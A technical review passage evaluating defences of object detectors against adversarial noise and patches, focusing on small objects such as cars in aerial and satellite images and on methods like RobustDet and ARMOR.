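Smaller differences in robustness between classifiers can disappear in a detector. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared eight backbones, none of them adversarially trained. Seven had learned from ImageNet without labels and one with them. Attacks cut their ImageNet accuracy by 46% to 57%. With the same backbones frozen inside a Faster R-CNN that detects people, attacks cut mAP by 75% to 85%. The backbone that did best under attack as a classifier came fourth as a detector, and the sixth-best classifier came first. The two rankings are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.02, calculated from the published averages).

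Çağatan and colleagues suspect that the parts specific to detection override the backbone's robustness. Li's results point the other way, but the two can be reconciled, because the eight backbones differed by only about eight points under attack on ImageNet and none had the robustness that adversarial training gives. A developer can expect a large difference between backbones to carry over to the detector, but a classification test is not a good basis for choosing between two ordinary backbones.

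Robustness to accidental corruption, such as noise or blur, also transfers unreliably to detectors. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) found that convolutional networks hardened against it kept less of their robustness when used in detectors than an ordinary Swin Transformer did.

Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, tried to avoid adversarial training by using a frozen diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, as the backbone. The detector that did best on clean VOC images scored 59.3% on them and 33.7% under a class attack. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack used the same settings that had made RobustDet look strong before Li's re-evaluation. One version, which did include adversarial training, scored slightly higher under the class attack than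 on clean images (57.2% against 57.0%), which shows that the attack was not finding the detector's weaknesses.

### Would it work from above?

All these detector results come from ordinary photographs. Apparently no one has published a test of an overhead detector whose backbone was adversarially trained on remote-sensing images. *REOBench* (2025) claims to be the first to examine the robustness of large pre-trained models in remote sensing, and says earlier research covered only models built for a single task. *Demotivate adversarial defense in remote sensing* (2021) applied an adversarial defence to overhead detectors themselves, but not to their pre-training. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) still lists adversarial robustness as an open problem even for scene classifiers.

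A developer could use a robust ImageNet backbone, since the weights are public and free. VOC is a favourable case because its everyday objects resemble those in ImageNet and usually fill a good part of the picture, whereas vehicles seen from above look different and take up little of the image. On COCO, where "small" means less than 32 by 32 pixels, Li's robust backbone raised Faster R-CNN's AP under the class attack from 15.5% to 22.2% for large objects, but only from 4.1% to 5.6% for small ones. The relative gains are similar, but an AP of 5.6% is of little use for finding cars. On clean images, the same detector's AP for small objects was 15.0%, compared with 24.3% without any defence.

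The alternative is to make a backbone robust on overhead scenes first. PatternNet and EuroSAT each have only about a fortieth as many images as ImageNet, and adversarial training on them can reduce accuracy substantially. In Rogannagari and Islam's tests, it lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 97.9% to 95.6% on PatternNet, but from 93.5% to 80.9% on EuroSAT. EuroSAT's images come from the Sentinel-2 satellites, whose colour pixels are 10 metres wide, so a car is smaller than a pixel. A backbone could learn robust features of fields and rivers from these images without learning any of vehicles. Even with sharper images, training on labels such as "car park" encourages the network to recognise the layout of the place more than to find each car.

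Unlabelled images might help with the shortage. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* describes a form of adversarial training that adds them through self-supervised learning. This would take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues estimate that adversarial pre-training on ImageNet takes three to four times as long as ordinary pre-training. But one organisation would need to do it only once, and others could build their detectors on the result, as Li's team did with the ImageNet weights.

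## Why small objects lose the most accuracy

Adversarial training reduces a detector's accuracy proportionally more on small objects than on large ones, and an attack then removes a larger share of what remains. Li and colleagues measured both losses on COCO at ε = 4, using a Faster R-CNN with a robust ResNet-50 backbone. COCO classes objects under 32 × 32 pixels as small and those of at least 96 × 96 as large, so a car in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels falls well within the small group. The table gives AP in per cent, averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

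| Object size | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Share lost | Adversarial training, class attack | Further share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.3 | 15.0 | 38% | 5.6 | 63% |
| Medium | 44.1 | 32.4 | 27% | 14.9 | 54% |
| Large | 52.6 | 40.7 | 23% | 22.2 | 45% |

Under attack, the robust detector reaches 23% of the ordinary detector's clean AP on small objects and 42% on large ones. Large objects lose more percentage points, 30.4 against 18.7, because their clean AP is higher to begin with. The ordinary detector's AP under attack is 0.1% or less at every size.

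Undefended detectors show the gap too, so adversarial training is not its only cause. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection*, computed whole-image noise with ε = 10 on two detectors and tested it on 23. A Faster R-CNN that was not used to compute the noise lost 27% of its AP on small objects and 14% on large ones. Every detector lost a larger share of its AP on small objects than on large ones, except one version of YOLOv3, which lost 21% on small objects and 22% on large ones.

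### Does robustness follow clean accuracy?

Li and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness on objects of a given size depends on its accuracy on those objects in clean images. For instance, DN-DETR is the best of their three detectors at finding large objects, both in clean images and under attack. If robustness were proportional to clean accuracy, each detector would keep the same share of its clean AP under attack at every object size. The table gives the actual shares, calculated from their results for the three adversarially trained detectors.

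| Detector | Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | class | 37% | 46% | 55% |
| FCOS | class | 39% | 48% | 55% |
| DN-DETR | class | 42% | 52% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | box | 65% | 66% | 68% |
| FCOS | box | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| DN-DETR | box | 66% | 75% | 84% |

The simple version of their conclusion fails for the class attack, because all three detectors keep clearly less of their accuracy on small objects. It holds quite well for the box attack on Faster R-CNN and FCOS, but not on DN-DETR. This may be because Faster R-CNN predicts a box's position relative to the size of a candidate box, whereas DETR-family detectors predict it relative to the whole image. The same error in DN-DETR's output therefore shifts a small box by a larger fraction of its size than a large box.

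The share of accuracy that survives an attack may still rise with clean accuracy, whatever the size of the object. The Faster R-CNN that started from an ordinary backbone scores 31.9% on large objects in clean images and 15.5% under the class attack. The one with the robust backbone scores almost the same on medium objects, 32.4% and 14.9%. But the first detector is less robust overall, so the larger size of the objects may have made up for its weaker training. These results don't show which explanation is right.

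### A shift of a few pixels

Even when a detector finds a small object, a slight error in the box can turn the detection into a miss. If a square box s pixels wide is the right size but lies δ pixels off in each direction, its IoU with the true box is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{(s-\delta)^2}{2s^2-(s-\delta)^2}$$

If a 16-pixel square box shifts 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically, it overlaps its original position by 12 × 12 = 144 square pixels. The two boxes together cover 368 square pixels, so the IoU is 0.39. The same shift gives a 128-pixel box an IoU of 0.88.

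| Box width | IoU after a 4-pixel shift each way | COCO thresholds passed | Largest shift allowed at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.39 | 0 of 10 | 2.9 pixels |
| 32 pixels | 0.62 | 3 of 10 | 5.9 pixels |
| 64 pixels | 0.78 | 6 of 10 | 11.7 pixels |
| 128 pixels | 0.88 | 8 of 10 | 23.5 pixels |

Whatever its size, a square box can shift by only about 18% of its width along both axes before its IoU falls below 0.5. Cars in satellite images allow an even smaller shift because they are narrow. For a car of 15 by 6 pixels, a shift of one pixel along both axes gives an IoU of 0.64, but a shift of two pixels, or 60 centimetres on the ground, gives 0.41.

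This effect lowers scores on clean images too. In *What Limits Small Object AP in Drone/Bird Detection?*, Gwon, Lee and Park trained a detector to find drones and birds in photographs. Its AP50 on small objects was 82.7%, but its AP averaged over the stricter thresholds was 55.3%. For large objects, the gap was six points. The detector usually found the small objects but drew loose boxes around them.

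It is less clear that loose boxes explain the extra loss under attack. If they did, the box attack should hurt small objects much more than large ones, but on Faster R-CNN it hurts them only slightly more. The runway tests by Lébé and colleagues, however, suggest that loose boxes do contribute. They limited the sensitivity of FCOS as they had with SSD, and called the resulting detector LipFCOS. On street scenes, LipFCOS scored 74.7% on clean images, 69.0% under a class attack and 70.7% under a box attack. On runways, which are usually very small in the image, it scored 88.8%, 67.1% and 37.4%. The two datasets differ in much more than object size, but AP50 requires an IoU of only 0.5, so the boxes must have moved a long way relative to the size of the runways.

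A box that is two pixels off does not matter to someone counting cars in a car park, so for that purpose a low AP makes the damage look worse than it is. The error matters more to someone who needs to know which of two adjacent parking bays a car is in.

### One or two feature cells

The feature grids in a backbone differ in stride, the width in pixels of the image block that each cell represents. Lébé and colleagues describe FCOS as making its predictions from five grids, with strides of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, and using the finer ones for small objects. A car of 15 by 6 pixels spans about two cells by one at stride 8, and is smaller than a single cell at stride 16. An airliner 120 pixels across spans 15 cells at stride 8, so if an attacker corrupts some of them, others may still hold enough evidence to detect it. The car has no spare cells, and the one or two it covers also contain asphalt.

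Small objects also give a detector fewer matching boxes to learn from. Many detectors learn to recognise an object from the candidate boxes that match it, often those with an IoU of at least 0.5. Suppose the candidates are 16 pixels wide and their centres are 8 pixels apart. A 16-pixel object midway between four centres is 4 pixels off in each direction from all four candidates, so the best IoU is 0.39 and none of them matches. A 128-pixel object in the same position matches all four candidates of its own size, and others further away. If the smallest candidates are 32 pixels wide, the IoU for a 16-pixel object can't exceed 16²/32² = 0.25. Detectors often accept the best available candidate when none matches, but they then have only one candidate from which to learn that object.

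In adversarial training, this imbalance can also affect the attack. An attack that maximises the loss over all matching boxes raises it most by targeting objects with many matches, so the detector is trained less against attacks on small objects, which have few. Chen and colleagues' class weighting reduces the imbalance between cars and buses, but not between near and distant cars.

Giving small objects more weight has so far helped only a little. Gwon and colleagues penalised errors on small boxes more heavily and raised AP on small objects from 55.3% to 57.0%. The result is for clean images and a detector that assigns one prediction to each object whatever its size, so it is weak evidence of how much a shortage of matching boxes matters in adversarial training.

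### More background than object

A small object gives the detector few pixels to work with. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) argues that this makes the part of YOLOv3 that handles small objects easier to deceive. However, when the noise covers the whole image, the attacker also has fewer pixels to change on a small object, so the pixel count alone does not explain why small objects lose more accuracy. The attacker's advantage probably comes from changing the pixels around the object, because a detector scores a small object using a region much larger than the object.

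Suppose each pixel of an object adds 1 to its score, and an attacker can subtract up to 0.1 through each pixel in a 50-by-50 window around the object. A car of 15 by 6 pixels adds 90, but the attacker can subtract 250. An object of 40 by 40 pixels adds 1,600, and the attacker can still subtract only 250. If the attacker could change only the object's own pixels, both scores would fall by at most 10%. Real detectors give more weight to pixels near the centre of the window, so this example exaggerates the effect.

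Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, found that detectors rely on the surroundings of small objects. They started from random images and adjusted the pixels until a detector confidently reported a chosen object in a chosen place. When the chosen object was small, a suitable setting also appeared, such as roads or houses with cars, and people with dogs. Large objects appeared with little coherent setting.

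Reducing this reliance can help against patches, but it can also lower accuracy on clean images. In tests of ARMOR, Wang and colleagues blacked out everything outside the labelled boxes during one phase of training. The detector's average confidence in cars carrying patches made specifically against it rose from 0.25 to 0.59, but AP on clean images fell from 100% to 64% because the detector reported many false objects in the background. After a final phase that mixed masked and ordinary images, clean AP returned to 100% and confidence under attack was 0.62. The test set had only 63 images from one street camera, and its cars were much larger than those in satellite images, where a detector might rely more on the surrounding road to find 15-pixel cars.

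A patch of fixed size can cover a small object completely, leaving the detector no part of it to recognise. *DetectorGuard* (2021) presents a defence meant to guarantee that a patch cannot hide an object without raising an alarm. It could give this guarantee for only a small share of objects, partly because many are smaller than the patch. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 0.6% of the area of a 416 by 416 image, and 44.5% of the objects in COCO cover less than that.

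### Texture and outlines

Another common explanation is that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore fine texture, which it needs more for detecting small objects than large ones. The claim about small objects is doubtful. When Cao and Johnson replaced the surface texture of objects in COCO photographs and left the background unchanged, the detectors' confidence fell more for large objects than for small ones. This suggests that detectors recognise small objects mainly by shape and setting.

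The explanation works better if "fine texture" includes outlines. In a car of 15 by 6 pixels, 38 of the 90 pixels (42%) lie along the edge, where car and road often mix. In an object of 120 by 120 pixels, only 3% do. A small car's whole shape therefore consists of detail one or two pixels wide. With ε = 4, an attacker can darken a light car by 4 and brighten the darker road by 4, which erases any outline with a contrast of 8 or less. A model trained to withstand this has to stop relying on such faint outlines, so it will also miss some cars in clean images.

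This fits the larger loss on small objects in clean images, but Li and colleagues did not test which image features their robust detectors had stopped using. Lébé and colleagues designed noise to make detectors report false objects. The noise that fooled an ordinary SSD looked mostly unstructured, while the noise that fooled LipSSD had larger shapes resembling cars or runways. They showed only a few examples, but these hint that LipSSD responds less to faint detail.

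### Cars and aircraft from above

There is less evidence from overhead images because most studies report one average for all object sizes. The UCAS-AOD dataset allows a rough comparison by size because it contains both cars and aircraft. Adversarially trained versions of SSD were less accurate on cars than on aircraft under attack. Where cars stood close together, the detectors often drew several overlapping boxes around the same car.

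This agrees with the COCO results, but cars and aircraft differ in more than size. An aircraft has a distinctive outline, while a car seen from above is close to a plain rectangle and usually has other cars nearby. Cars are also harder to detect in clean images, so a lower score under attack does not show that they lost a larger share of their original accuracy.

Small objects may be the least vulnerable to printed patches, which became less effective as height increased in simulations by Shrestha and colleagues. A small car in a satellite image may therefore be the easiest target for an attacker who can edit the image file but the hardest for one who has to use a printed patch.

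### Remedies tested under attack

A better backbone improves accuracy on objects of all sizes but doesn't close the gap between small and large ones. When Li and colleagues replaced the robust ResNet-50 in Faster R-CNN with a robust ConvNeXt-T, AP under the class attack rose from 5.6% to 7.4% on small objects and from 22.2% to 28.7% on large ones, a relative gain of about 30% in both cases. When they also deepened the ConvNeXt-T backbones and slimmed down the detection heads, AP on small objects rose by 0.4 points for Faster R-CNN and FCOS but fell by 0.2 for DN-DETR.

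Multi-scale features help less under attack than on clean images. FCOS uses them, while this version of DN-DETR works from a single grid. With ordinary training, FCOS leads by 7.0 points on small objects in clean images. After adversarial training, its lead is 3.9 points, and 1.1 under the class attack. Li and colleagues suggest that designs meant to help with small objects stop working properly under attack. The two detectors also differ in other ways, so a fairer test would remove the finer grids from one detector and attack both versions.

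The evidence on input resolution is also indirect. On PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN gained more than SSD from a robust backbone, which Li and colleagues attribute to its higher input resolution (1,000 by 600 pixels). But with ordinary backbones, Faster R-CNN had no advantage over SSD under the class attack. Higher resolution may therefore help a detector use robust features, but it apparently doesn't create them.

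*An Effective and Robust Detector for Logo Detection* (2021) reports that training and testing at several image sizes, with the short side ranging from 800 to 1,100 pixels, improved both robustness and the detection of small logos. According to the paper, robustness improved because resizing breaks up the structure of the adversarial noise. Resizing should work against noise made for one size, but an attacker who knows the detector's image sizes can design noise that works at all of them.

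### Remedies tested only on clean images

Developers of overhead detectors often cut a scene into smaller tiles and enlarge each one before detection. If the tiles are 512 pixels a side instead of 1,024 and the software doubles their width and height, the car of 15 by 6 pixels becomes 30 by 12 and spans about four feature cells by two. The car then fits the detector's grid and candidate boxes better, although enlarging it adds no detail. Detection also takes longer, because a Gaofen-2 scene would need about 4,800 tiles instead of 1,200 if the overlap were halved as well. Smaller tiles also cut off more of the surroundings.

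Whether enlarging the image helps under attack depends partly on where the attacker adds the noise. An attacker who alters the original file can choose one value per colour for each original pixel, and the software then enlarges the noise along with the car. Altering the enlarged tile instead gives the attacker four times as many values to choose. A fair test for satellite images would add the noise to the original scene and let the attacker account for the enlargement.

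Super-resolution uses a network to fill in plausible detail. Woo and Lee mention a system that combined it with detection and found small vehicles more reliably. Under attack, this network could smooth away the adversarial noise or turn it into convincing false detail. An adaptive attack would have to target it and the detector together.

A sharper camera adds information, but it also puts more pixels on any patch on the roof. A finer feature grid has a similar trade-off. At stride 4, the car spans about four cells by two, but a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel tile has 65,536 cells instead of the 16,384 at stride 8. Nearly all the extra cells are background, where an attack can create false objects.

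In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues knew of no research specifically on defending small objects, and Li and colleagues still list adversarial training designed for small objects as future work. Such training could give each size group an equal share of the attack's loss, much as Chen and colleagues did for classes. Researchers could test whether size itself causes the drop in accuracy by attacking one detector on the same cars at several resolutions, with the same attack budget, and comparing the share of clean AP it retains at each resolution.

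## Training experiments on aerial and satellite datasets

Few teams have trained detectors on overhead images to withstand attacks. Most adapted methods developed on PASCAL VOC, training on images with faint noise added throughout. Their reported gains are modest or hard to judge, and at least one team probably tested with too weak an attack. ARMOR, published in August 2026, trains on random patches placed on cars. It did far better against adversarial patches than the methods it was compared with, but the tests cover only cars seen by a few low cameras.

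### Ships, aircraft and a mixed dataset

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Object Detector with Consistency Regularization in Remote Sensing Images*, built on RobustDet, the detector that mixes its filters differently for each image and later failed under smaller attack steps. RobustDet gives each set of filters a single weight. The new detector also calculates weights for the parts of each filter:

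$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\left(s_i \odot p_i \odot q_i \odot W_i\right)$$

Here W_i is one set of filters and a_i is its overall weight. The other weights apply to positions within a filter (s_i), input channels (p_i) and output channels (q_i), and ⊙ means multiplication along the matching dimension. The detector can therefore reduce the weight of one noisy channel without reducing the weight of the whole set. This design also cut the parameter count from 114.7 million to 41.6 million.

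The team's other addition concerns the decoder, a part of the network that tries to rebuild the clean image from the detector's features. One version of RobustDet already had a decoder. Li, Fang and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the predictions for the rebuilt image and those for the clean original. They measured the difference with a weighted variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose ordinary form is

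$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

P and Q are the two sets of class probabilities. If the detector gives a ship a probability of 90% in the clean image and 50% in the rebuilt image, the divergence is 0.10. If the second probability is 85%, the divergence is 0.003.

The team trained SSD on a mixture of clean and attacked images. HRSC2016 provided 436 training images of ships, UCAS-AOD 1,110 of cars and aircraft, and DIOR 11,725 covering 20 object classes. All the test attacks changed the whole image. Two were 20-step PGD attacks with ε = 8, one on the class loss and one on the box loss. The others were Chen and colleagues' class-weighted attack and DAG, an older 150-step attack on the class predictions. The table gives mAP on HRSC2016, in per cent.

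| Detector | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Class-weighted attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustDet | 81.0 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 11.1 | 13.5 |
| Li, Fang and colleagues | about 83 | 15.4 | 16.6 | 15.7 | 19.5 |

The new detector was better in every column, but it still lost more than three quarters of its accuracy under each attack. It beat RobustDet by at most 4.3 points on UCAS-AOD and by 1.3 to 1.6 points under attack on DIOR. Changing the backbone from VGG16 to ResNet-50 made little difference on the ship images. The team concluded that accuracy under attack was still too low for practical use.

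RobustDet did much worse on ships than on everyday photographs. Dong's team had reported that it scored 41.5% under a class attack on VOC, more than half of its clean score, whereas on HRSC2016 it kept about 13%. One reason may be that VOC has 38 times as many training images, but the objects and scenes also differ, so these results cannot show how much the amount of data mattered.

The team also tested the detector without the consistency penalty and reports that the penalty improved the result under DAG by 35.87%. This must be a relative gain, from about 14.3% to 19.5%, because the scores in the table are too low for a gain of 35.87 percentage points. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy by 2.95%.

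### Was the attack strong enough?

Li, Fang and colleagues give the budget and number of steps for their PGD attack but not the step size. They state that all their settings match those of earlier robust detectors, including RobustDet. Xiao Li and colleagues re-tested those detectors on VOC with smaller steps and reported that the earlier teams had used steps as large as the whole budget. The step size on the ship images was therefore probably 8, the setting that had made RobustDet look robust.

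Nobody appears to have re-tested the 2023 detector in this way, although its code is public. It may share RobustDet's weakness, because it also chooses its filters according to the image, and an attacker may be able to steer that choice with small steps. But Dong and colleagues trained RobustDet with a discriminator to separate clean from attacked images, while the loss Li, Fang and colleagues used for the 2023 detector has no such term. The specific method that defeated RobustDet might therefore work less well on the 2023 detector.

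The 2023 detector does about as well as an ordinary SSD on clean ship images, which is another reason to doubt its robustness. In the VOC re-test, every detector that kept substantial robustness lost at least ten points on clean images, and RobustDet, which lost almost nothing, had no robustness. Finding ships against water may be an easier task, so robust training may reduce clean accuracy less. But until someone runs the attack with smaller steps, the scores of 15% to 20% are upper limits.

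### Equal weight for every class

In *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested their method on VOC and DIOR. Their training attack accounts for a detector's separate tasks, as Zhang and Wang's did, and balances the classes, as Chen's did. It also targets the confidence score that some detectors predict separately from the class.

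Ci's team reports substantially higher mAP under PGD, gains against both white-box and black-box attacks, and high accuracy on clean images. The important comparison is with equally well-tuned plain adversarial training. When Xiao Li's team ran that comparison on VOC, neither of the two older ideas beat plain adversarial training by more than 2.5 points. Balancing the training attack across classes could matter more on DIOR if a few common classes would otherwise dominate it, but it could not have helped on HRSC2016, where every object is a ship.

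Class balancing can also raise mAP while making the detector miss more objects in total, because mAP gives every class the same weight however many objects it has. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 cars and 50 bridges. Under attack, a balanced detector finds 10 percentage points more of the bridges and 2 points fewer of the cars than an unbalanced one, so it finds 5 more bridges but misses 20 more cars. If AP moves in step with recall, mAP rises by 4 points. Whether the balanced detector is an improvement depends on whether the user needs to find bridges or count traffic.

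### Pre-training without labels

On VOC, starting from a robust backbone helped more than any refinement of the training attack. *Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces adversarial pre-training for overhead detectors. This pre-training is the closest published counterpart to the robust ImageNet backbones, but it does not train the backbone to classify scenes.

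The method uses masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. This needs no labels, because the original image provides the correct answer. The masking pattern suits transformers that process images at several levels of detail. In the adversarial version, an attack makes the task harder, which pushes the network towards features that stay stable under small changes to the image. The developer then attaches a detection head and trains on labelled overhead images, with or without further adversarial training.

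Zhang, Lam and colleagues report better detection than with earlier pre-training methods on three datasets, both on clean images and under attack. The improvement appeared even when the detector was not trained on attacked images after pre-training. Strong robustness would be surprising in that case, because Awais's team found on VOC that ordinary detector training overwrites nearly all of a backbone's robustness. A small gain, such as accuracy under attack rising from 1% to 5%, would not be surprising, because better features can raise accuracy on clean images and also preserve slightly more of it under attack.

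The "simultaneous improvements" in the team's summary also depend on the baseline. Xiao Li's robust backbone improved both clean and robust accuracy over other adversarially trained detectors, but its clean accuracy was still more than ten points below that of an undefended detector. A detector that avoided the trade-off entirely would match the best undefended detector on clean images and resist a PGD attack with small steps.

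### When labels are scarce

Adversarial training cannot use unlabelled images directly, because the detector's loss is undefined without the correct boxes. Wang and colleagues point out that aerial footage is abundant. Labels are scarce because each site has its own camera angle, height and light, and people have to draw boxes on images from that site by hand.

The team took a detector that could already find cars from above and tried to fine-tune it with adversarial training on 780 labelled images from one street. Training was "highly unstable" and gave bad results in every setting, but the team left out the figures, so the finding is hard to weigh. A lower learning rate or a robust backbone might have helped, as both did on VOC, though with 16,551 training images. The result suggests that standard adversarial training may fail on a small dataset, but it does not establish how many labels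 the method needs.

With a pre-training method such as masked image modelling, a detector learns partly from unlabelled images. ARMOR instead makes more use of the bounding-box labels the developer already has.

### How ARMOR trains

Wang and colleagues assume that realistic images occupy only a small part, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible images. On-manifold adversarial training uses only attacks that stay within this manifold, so that the model learns to resist changes to meaningful features. It normally needs a generative model to identify realistic changes. According to the team, training the generative model takes about 10,000 images, even when starting from an existing model.

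ARMOR replaces the generative model with the labelled boxes and the optimised attack with random colours. Training has three phases:

1. The developer fine-tunes the detector on ordinary images from the site.
2. The software blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a patch of random pixels in the middle of each box. It generates new pixels on every pass through the data.
3. Training continues on a mixture of these masked images and the original ones.

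Masking forces the detector to recognise a car from the car itself. But the detector can also learn the shortcut of reporting an object wherever the image isn't black. The third phase corrects this by training it on ordinary street images again. At test time, the detector works on unaltered images.

The team first trained a YOLOv3 detector on COWC, then used 843 labelled images of the side street that Du's team had filmed from a tenth floor. The first 780 were for training and the last 63 for testing. Software made ten copies of each training image and changed the light or season or added rain, snow or fog, producing about 7,800 images of the same street.

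### Cars under a patch

For the attacks, the team designed two patches, each meant to work on every car. One targeted the original detector, and the other, a defence-aware patch, targeted ARMOR. The team favoured smooth patterns and printable colours, and varied each patch's size, angle and brightness during the design.

The main measure was mean confidence, the average score the detector gave the labelled cars. The baselines were a detector with ordinary fine-tuning and the same detector with four added defences, most of which clean the image before detection.

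| Patch on the cars | Original detector | Fine-tuned detector, with or without added defences | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.83 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.92 |
| made for the original detector | 0.14 | 0.31–0.48 | 0.73 |
| defence-aware | 0.14 | 0.14–0.30 | 0.62 |

ARMOR is the only method whose average stayed above the usual threshold of 0.5. It scored higher against a patch made for it than the other methods did against a patch made for another model. The comparison also favoured the four added defences, because their "defence-aware" patch targeted the underlying fine-tuned detector and ignored the defence added to it. A fully adaptive attack might have lowered their scores further.

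The team added the components one at a time to see which mattered. The table gives mean confidence and, in the last two columns, AP on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Confidence, clean | Confidence, patch for original detector | Confidence, defence-aware patch | AP, clean | AP, defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| plus simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
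| plus random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| plus masked phase | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| random patches and mixed phase, no masked phase | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| full ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Random patches alone raised confidence under the defence-aware attack by only 0.11. Most of the protection comes from masking, and the mixed phase restores the AP lost to masking. Against a patch made for the original detector, training without the separate masked phase gave the best result, 0.78. The separate masked phase is therefore useful mainly against an attacker who knows the defence.

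ARMOR's advantage is smaller when measured by AP. Against the defence-aware patch, AP was already 0.95 with simulated weather as the only defence, and full ARMOR raised it to 0.97. Confidence with simulated weather alone averaged only 0.14, but the patched cars still ranked above nearly everything else in the image, so an operator could have found most of them by lowering the threshold. Full ARMOR's main benefit at this site was to keep cars above a fixed threshold, which is valuable when nobody knows that an attack is under way. A busier scene would probably contain more car-like objects with low scores, so lowering the threshold there would cause more false alarms.

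Simulated weather had a large effect on AP, but this does not mean that training on weather generally defends against attacks. *NIRNet* (2025) describes a detector trained to cope with cloud, which gained 2.16 points of mAP on Hazy-DIOR, a test set of cloudy images. Cloud is not designed to fool a detector, so this gain is not evidence of adversarial robustness. In the side street, the copies with simulated weather may have helped mostly by adding variety to a small dataset.

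### Is the theory behind it right?

Wang and colleagues examined ARMOR's features for signs that it had learned only those that matter for cars. They estimated that the features varied from image to image in 1.64 independent directions, compared with 1.74 for the original detector. This difference is small, given that the estimates had a standard deviation of more than 0.5. ARMOR's features were also slightly easier to describe with a locally flat surface, as the theory predicts.

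These measurements compare ARMOR with a detector that had never trained on the street. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 780 images might have changed the features similarly, so comparing ARMOR with the fine-tuned detector would have tested the theory better. The ablation is stronger evidence that masking works, whatever the reason.

### Stronger attacks and a drone

The team then varied the defence-aware attack in five ways. Switching to a simpler optimiser weakened it, leaving ARMOR's confidence at 0.66, but the other four changes strengthened it. The most effective change was to start from random colours instead of the patch made for the original detector, which lowered the average car's confidence to 0.48, just below the threshold. ARMOR's main result of 0.62 is therefore not its worst case, and combining the successful changes might lower confidence further.

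Patches on the ground around a car had little additional effect. With these patches, ARMOR's confidence was 0.78, compared with 0.21 to 0.66 for its rivals. The patches came from Du's team and targeted the original detector. The researchers did not make defence-aware versions, which would have taken over 600 times as much computation as a roof patch.

A second dataset had only 541 images, taken by a drone over a crowded car park. The next table shows results for this dataset and for the tests on printed patches. All values are mean confidence.

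| Test | Original detector | Fine-tuned detector | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car park, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park, patch for original detector | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Car park, defence-aware patch | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Side street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Side street, printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Fast model cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Fast model cars, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

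ARMOR did even better in the car park than in the street, and knowing about the defence gave the attacker almost no advantage there. Fine-tuning alone also helped more in the car park, so ARMOR's margin over it was smaller. With simulated bad weather in the side-street test images, ARMOR averaged 0.85 without a patch and 0.54 with a defence-aware patch.

The team also trained YOLOv11n, a detector with about a twentieth as many parameters as YOLOv3, and attacked it with a patch made for the larger model. Its confidence under attack was 0.68 with ARMOR and 0.55 with ordinary fine-tuning. The original YOLOv11n averaged only 0.12 on clean images, so most of the improvement came from training on data from the site, with or without ARMOR.

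### Printed patches and moving cars

For the physical trial, the team printed the patch made for the original detector and stuck it to car roofs in the side street. ARMOR detected the cars with an average confidence of 0.75, compared with 0.38 for the fine-tuned detector and 0.01 for the original. This is the most direct evidence that training can protect an overhead detector against a physical patch.

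The trial did not include a printed defence-aware patch, which had been the harder test digitally. It also apparently had no baseline footage of the same cars without patches, because the clean scores in the comparison are identical to those from the digital test images. The original detector gave lower scores with the printed patch than with the digital one (0.01 against 0.14), although printing usually weakens a patch. Differences in the cars, the light or the camera could partly explain the lower scores.

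ARMOR was weaker on fast-moving cars. Driving fast on a small street would have been dangerous, so the team filmed three palm-sized model cars with pull-back motors. The images were blurred, and the detectors had been trained only on the side street. On unpatched cars, ARMOR's confidence averaged 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the fine-tuned detector. The standard deviation was 0.27, so ARMOR's confidence probably fell below 0.5 for some of them.

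Wang and colleagues suspect that the masking is responsible because it trains the detector to depend on the car's appearance. Blur changes that appearance but leaves the surrounding road sharp, so a detector that also uses the road can still rely on that context. Adding blurred cars to the training images would be a simple remedy to try.

### Optimised noise or random patches?

The noise-trained detectors protect against an attacker who can edit the image file, while ARMOR protects against one who can put a patch on or beside a car. No study has compared the two approaches on the same overhead dataset. ARMOR's developers did not test it against noise over the whole image. Li, Fang and colleagues did not test their detector against patches, although they consider patches the more likely form of attack on overhead images.

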